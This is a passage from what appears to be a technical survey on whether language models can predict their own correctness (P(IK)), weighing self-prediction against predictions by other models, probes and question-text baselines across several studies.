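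The early estimates from Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model are harder to correct. They averaged 0.88 on SimpleQA and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but the model answered 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 57% of the TriviaQA questions. No reasonable curve can map 0.88 to 0.05 and 0.89 to 0.57. A user could fit a separate curve for each kind of question, but then nearly all the useful information would come from the kind of question rather than the model's estimates.

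## Does the predictor read the model or the question?

A P(IK) predictor may rely on the model's own knowledge or only on how hard the question is. These are hard to tell apart because different models tend to fail on the same questions.

The usual test compares a predictor built from the model itself with one built from a different model of about the same ability. Researchers record which questions the original model answers correctly and train both predictors on that record. If the original model has information about its own chances of success that the other model lacks, the predictor built from it should do better.

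### Two models trained on different data

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

They first trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA. They then looked at the disagreement subset, which contains the test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the average scores:

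| Predictor | Where only A was right (650 questions) | Where only B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Trained from model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave scores about 0.06 higher to the questions that it got right. If both predictors had learned only how hard each question is in general, the two rows would be the same.

The gap is small, and the scores for the two groups of questions overlap heavily. Some overlap is unavoidable, because models also disagree by chance. If two models both have a success rate of 0.4 on a question and each answers once, exactly one of them will be right 48% of the time, and no predictor could reliably identify which one.

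A bigger weakness of the comparison is that each predictor was trained on its own model's results. Suppose B's pretraining data made it better at questions about pop music. Any model trained on B's results could learn to give those questions higher scores. So the gap shows that P(IK) reflects something specific to each model, but another model trained on the same results might have learned it too.

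Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. The two models predicted A's results almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. B predicted its own results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.8717 compared with 0.8460. The findings were much the same when they tested only the questions on which the models differed.

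If self-knowledge were all that mattered, each model should have won on its own results, but A only tied. If B were simply the better starting model, it should have won on A's results as well. The numbers do fit a mixture of the two. Let s be the advantage a model has in predicting itself, and b the advantage B has in predicting any model. On B's results the two advantages add up, and on A's results they work against each other:

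s + b = 0.8717 − 0.8460 = 0.0257

s − b = 0.8633 − 0.8631 = 0.0002.

Solving these gives about 0.013 for both s and b.

This calculation assumes that B has the same general advantage whichever model it predicts, which may be false. B's pretraining data could have given it a better grasp of the topics on which its own results vary. B would then be the better predictor of its own results without any self-knowledge, and s could be zero. Kadavath and colleagues also give only one figure for each combination, so we don't know how much the AUROCs would change if they repeated the training.

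### When the outsider does better

Xiao and colleagues argue that models have little or no privileged access to their own correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama was right, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.788.

That result is about P(True), where Qwen has an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%, so Qwen can often identify Llama's wrong answers. Llama is also poorly suited to detecting its own mistakes, because whatever led it to choose a wrong option may also lead it to judge that option correct.

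When the predictors saw only the question, as P(IK) requires, Llama and Qwen were about equally accurate at predicting either model's success. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Qwen predicted its own success with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. Xiao and colleagues also tested smaller models from several families and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

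Their AUROCs are less conclusive. The table shows the results of the calculation above for three of their pairs, with the 2022 pair for comparison. In each row, the self-advantage s is the average of X's lead in predicting X and Y's lead in predicting Y.

| X and Y | X predicts X | Y predicts X | Y predicts Y | X predicts Y | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (2022) | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.013 |
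| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.013 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

The self-advantage is positive in every row, but this is weak evidence because each AUROC from Xiao and colleagues has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B appears in two of the rows. The results are still at least as consistent with a small self-advantage as with no self-advantage.

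Which model makes the prediction can matter much more than whether it is predicting itself. In the last row, Qwen3-8B's lead in predicting Qwen2.5-7B is about six times the self-advantage.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models at once. Given only the question, this predictor was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors each trained on one model's results. The other models' results help because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the predictors had relied mainly on information specific to one model, results from seven others should have added little.

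### How much a small outsider can learn from the question

Text-only classifiers had already beaten linear probes on trivia, which showed that a question's text can be enough to predict success on familiar kinds of question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) looked at why this works and tried to measure how much of a probe's score the question's text explains.

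Several common test sets contain shortcuts for the predictor. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B gets most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others, so a predictor can do well by recognising the domain. HotpotQA includes questions with only two possible answers, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Some datasets also have incomplete answer lists. If the list gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader will reject the correct answer "mathematics", and the predictor can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

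To estimate the total effect of such shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer each question correctly. sBERT captures topic and wording well but is too small to know many facts, so they assume that its predictions depend only on the question. They call this classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Subtracting it from the score of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states gives their estimate of what the model itself contributes:

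model's contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE.

The table gives the results for ParaRel, first with the same domains in training and testing and then with different ones. The last row is for HotpotQA without the two-answer questions.

| Test | AQE | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
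| HotpotQA, no two-answer questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |

On the original ParaRel test, a tiny predictor with no access to the model's internals gets most of the way to the probe's high AUROC of 0.888. On new domains, the probe's AUROC drops sharply, and more of its remaining performance seems to depend on the model.

The subtraction is only a rough guide and can err in either direction. sBERT may miss things about the question that a larger outside model would recognise, such as how famous a minor author is, and the method would then wrongly attribute that information to the model being tested. The method can also attribute too much to the question, because the same information may be available from both sources. If a model is strong on physics, its hidden states may show directly whether it knows a physics fact, but subtracting the AQE attributes to the question everything the topic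 could have predicted.

Another result supports the idea that some of the signal comes from the model. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave to candidates for the first token. This score had an AUROC of 0.692 on ParaRel's original domains, far below the probe's, but it reached 0.731 on new domains and beat the probe there. A few probabilities contain very little information about a question's topic, so a predictor that uses them can learn little about which domains are hard.

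### How agreement between models can hide a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that the outsider test can miss privileged access, because an outside model's own chances of success predict the target model's chances well.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. Only A is right on 10, and only B is right on the other 10. A probe that predicts A will be right exactly where B was right is correct on 80 of the 100 questions, with an AUROC of about 0.79, although it uses no information about A. It is wrong on all 20 questions where only one model is right.

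A real outside probe sees B's hidden states but not B's results. Those hidden states contain clues to whether B will succeed. If A's and B's results usually agree, a probe trained on A's results will learn to use those clues. It could then predict A's results as well as a probe on A's hidden states, even if each model has private information about itself.

Ashuach and colleagues found that models do agree this often. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

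Linear probes were trained to predict each target model's results from its own hidden states or from another model's, all taken at the end of the question. On the full test sets, the target's own states gave no advantage in mathematics, and on factual questions they gave one only when the target was Gemma. Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage could simply mean that its states represent questions better.

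The researchers then tested the same probes on the disagreement subset alone. They did not retrain the probes because A always fails on those questions when B succeeds, so an outside probe trained on them could learn to predict B's success and reverse the prediction.

On the disagreements, the probe on the target's own states beat the outside probes for all three models on all three factual datasets. In mathematics it had no advantage. To see whether this held for a larger model, Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as another outsider for the three smaller models. The table gives the target's lead in AUROC over the best outside model, averaged over layers:

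| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The smaller models kept their lead on factual questions against the stronger outsider, although the lead was not statistically significant for Gemma or Qwen2.5-7B on Mintaka. The larger model had a similar lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka, so there is no evidence here that privileged access grows with size.

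Ashuach and colleagues describe the gain on factual questions as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the target's own probe closes:

share closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC).

The raw gain is only about 0.02. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. So even a probe on Gemma's own hidden states does barely better than chance at predicting which contested questions Gemma will get right. Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores here because models tend to disagree on questions where they are uncertain.

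The lead was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and then grew towards the end of the network. We would expect this pattern if the private signal came from looking up a fact, since the early layers mostly process the wording. In mathematics, no layer gave a consistent lead, and on GSM1K the outside probes were mostly better. The size of that difference is uncertain because GSM1K produced only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of smaller models.

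The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense. Whether a model knows the birth year of a minor author depends on whether the year was in its training data and whether the model retained it. Whether it can solve a mathematics problem depends more on the number and kind of steps, which another capable model can also recognise. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a problem's difficulty for a model differs from its difficulty for people, because another language model may share the first model's weaknesses.

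### Whether the disagreement test is fair to outsiders

The same example with 100 questions shows how the test could mislead. Suppose A's hidden states contain only information about the general difficulty of the question. A probe on them gets 50% of the disagreements right, while the outside probe that copies B's results gets 0%. A's probe scores 50 percentage points higher without any private information about A. This happens because the test uses only questions on which B's result is the opposite of A's, which lowers the score of any outside probe that relies on clues to B's success.

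Even then, the penalty appears only if B's hidden states contain something specific to B. If both models' states contained only the same public information, their probes would make similar predictions and there would be no gap. The selection can therefore exaggerate the target's private signal, or make the target appear to have one when only the outsider does, but it can't easily create a gap when neither model has a private signal.

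Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection, that the disagreements are unusual questions near the limit of what the models know, which might favor a model's own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more than the target's own. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't address the penalty for copying, which would also make the outside probes lose more.

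Judging by the published figures, the penalty seems modest but may still matter. A probe that copied the other model would have an AUROC of 0, while the shares closed imply scores of about 0.46 to 0.56 for the best outside models. But for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the implied score for the target's own probe is also about 0.50 or slightly lower when averaged over layers. Its lead there could come entirely from the outside model's probe scoring below chance.

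The evidence is stronger at the best layer, where the implied TriviaQA scores are between 0.53 and 0.59 for the three smaller models' own probes and between 0.48 and 0.55 for the outsiders. Choosing the best layer from the results inflates a probe's score somewhat, but these scores still suggest that the hidden states contain a weak signal about the target itself.

A third model would make a fairer outsider. If model C predicted A's results on the questions where A and B disagree, the selection would not force signs of C's success to predict A's failure. The self-advantages calculated from Xiao and colleagues' results are also small and positive, and they avoid this problem because they use the full test set.

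### What the private signal could be

One mechanism the predictor may rely on is one that detects whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many possible features, only a few of them active at once. They found directions in the hidden states that distinguish people, movies and other entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't.

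By changing the hidden state along these directions, Ferrando and colleagues could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. They had found the directions in the base model, which suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism. The directions also interfered with later parts of the network that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

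A name detector of this kind would count as privileged access in the outsider test. Two models with different training data recognise different names, so a model's own recognition of a name is better evidence that it will answer correctly than another model's recognition is. Such a detector might produce the lead that Ashuach and colleagues found in the later layers on factual questions.

They also have evidence that correctness prediction in general depends heavily on names. They removed everything from each question except named entities and nouns, then trained probes on the resulting hidden states. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, where difficulty depends on how the quantities relate, the probes did no better than guessing. Much of this signal may still be public, since other models will recognise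 many of the same names.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer, as when Mistral 7B's wrong answer about A. A. Milne got a high probe score. Ashuach and colleagues cite similar evidence from Chi and colleagues that a model's internal states when it retrieves a wrong fact can look just like those behind a correct answer.

Whether this amounts to introspection depends on the definition. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that changing the state would change the description. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just translate the state into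 words.

P(IK) meets the condition about earlier output, because the model has not answered yet. Ferrando and colleagues' interventions show that refusals depend causally on whether the model recognises a name, though a refusal is a cruder report than a probability. The final condition is much harder to establish. The hidden state may represent only that "Milne" is a familiar name, and the predictor can then learn during P(IK) training that familiar names tend to go with correct answers. The predictor could work this way without the model representing whether it knows when Milne was born.

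Lindsey's own experiments don't directly demonstrate representations of this kind either. They tested whether Claude models could notice a concept that Lindsey had added to their hidden states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This suggests a model can sometimes report on its internal state, but it is little evidence about whether a model can tell which facts it knows.

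### Predicting behavior other than success

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, also applied the outsider test to predictions of what a model will do, regardless of whether its answer is correct, and found a much larger self-advantage. They trained models to predict properties of their own hypothetical responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained other models to predict the same properties of the target model's responses.

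On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. On average, each model predicted itself about 15 percentage points more accurately than the other model did. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

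Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes what it would write and then uses that to report the requested property. If asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" and then report "u". The method failed when the property depended on a longer output, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write.

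This kind of access would help less with P(IK). A model that can predict its answer will be "James Monroe" still has to judge whether Monroe was the third president, and the error behind the answer will affect that judgement too. Access to the coming answer could show how strongly the model favors it, which often predicts whether a trivia answer is correct, but it can't show that a confident answer is wrong.

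Two studies from 2026 found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves on broader questions about behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their response. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of each model's behavior. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did.

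Karvonen and colleagues point out that Belinda Li and colleagues did find a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer. Karvonen's group suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that on a varied set of tasks a model may need far more data to learn the target's general habits before private information can make a difference.

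*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) showed 12 models the exact test items from nine evaluations and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behavior, compared with 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. Newer and more capable models showed no clear improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

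One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy on different MMLU subjects, which makes it the closest to P(IK). In that evaluation, a model's predictions about itself correlated with its accuracy at 0.43, while the average accuracy of the other models correlated with it at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add very little. But averaging accuracy over a whole subject hides differences in which individual facts each model knows. Ashuach and colleagues found their small private signal in those differences, so the MMLU result doesn't rule it out.
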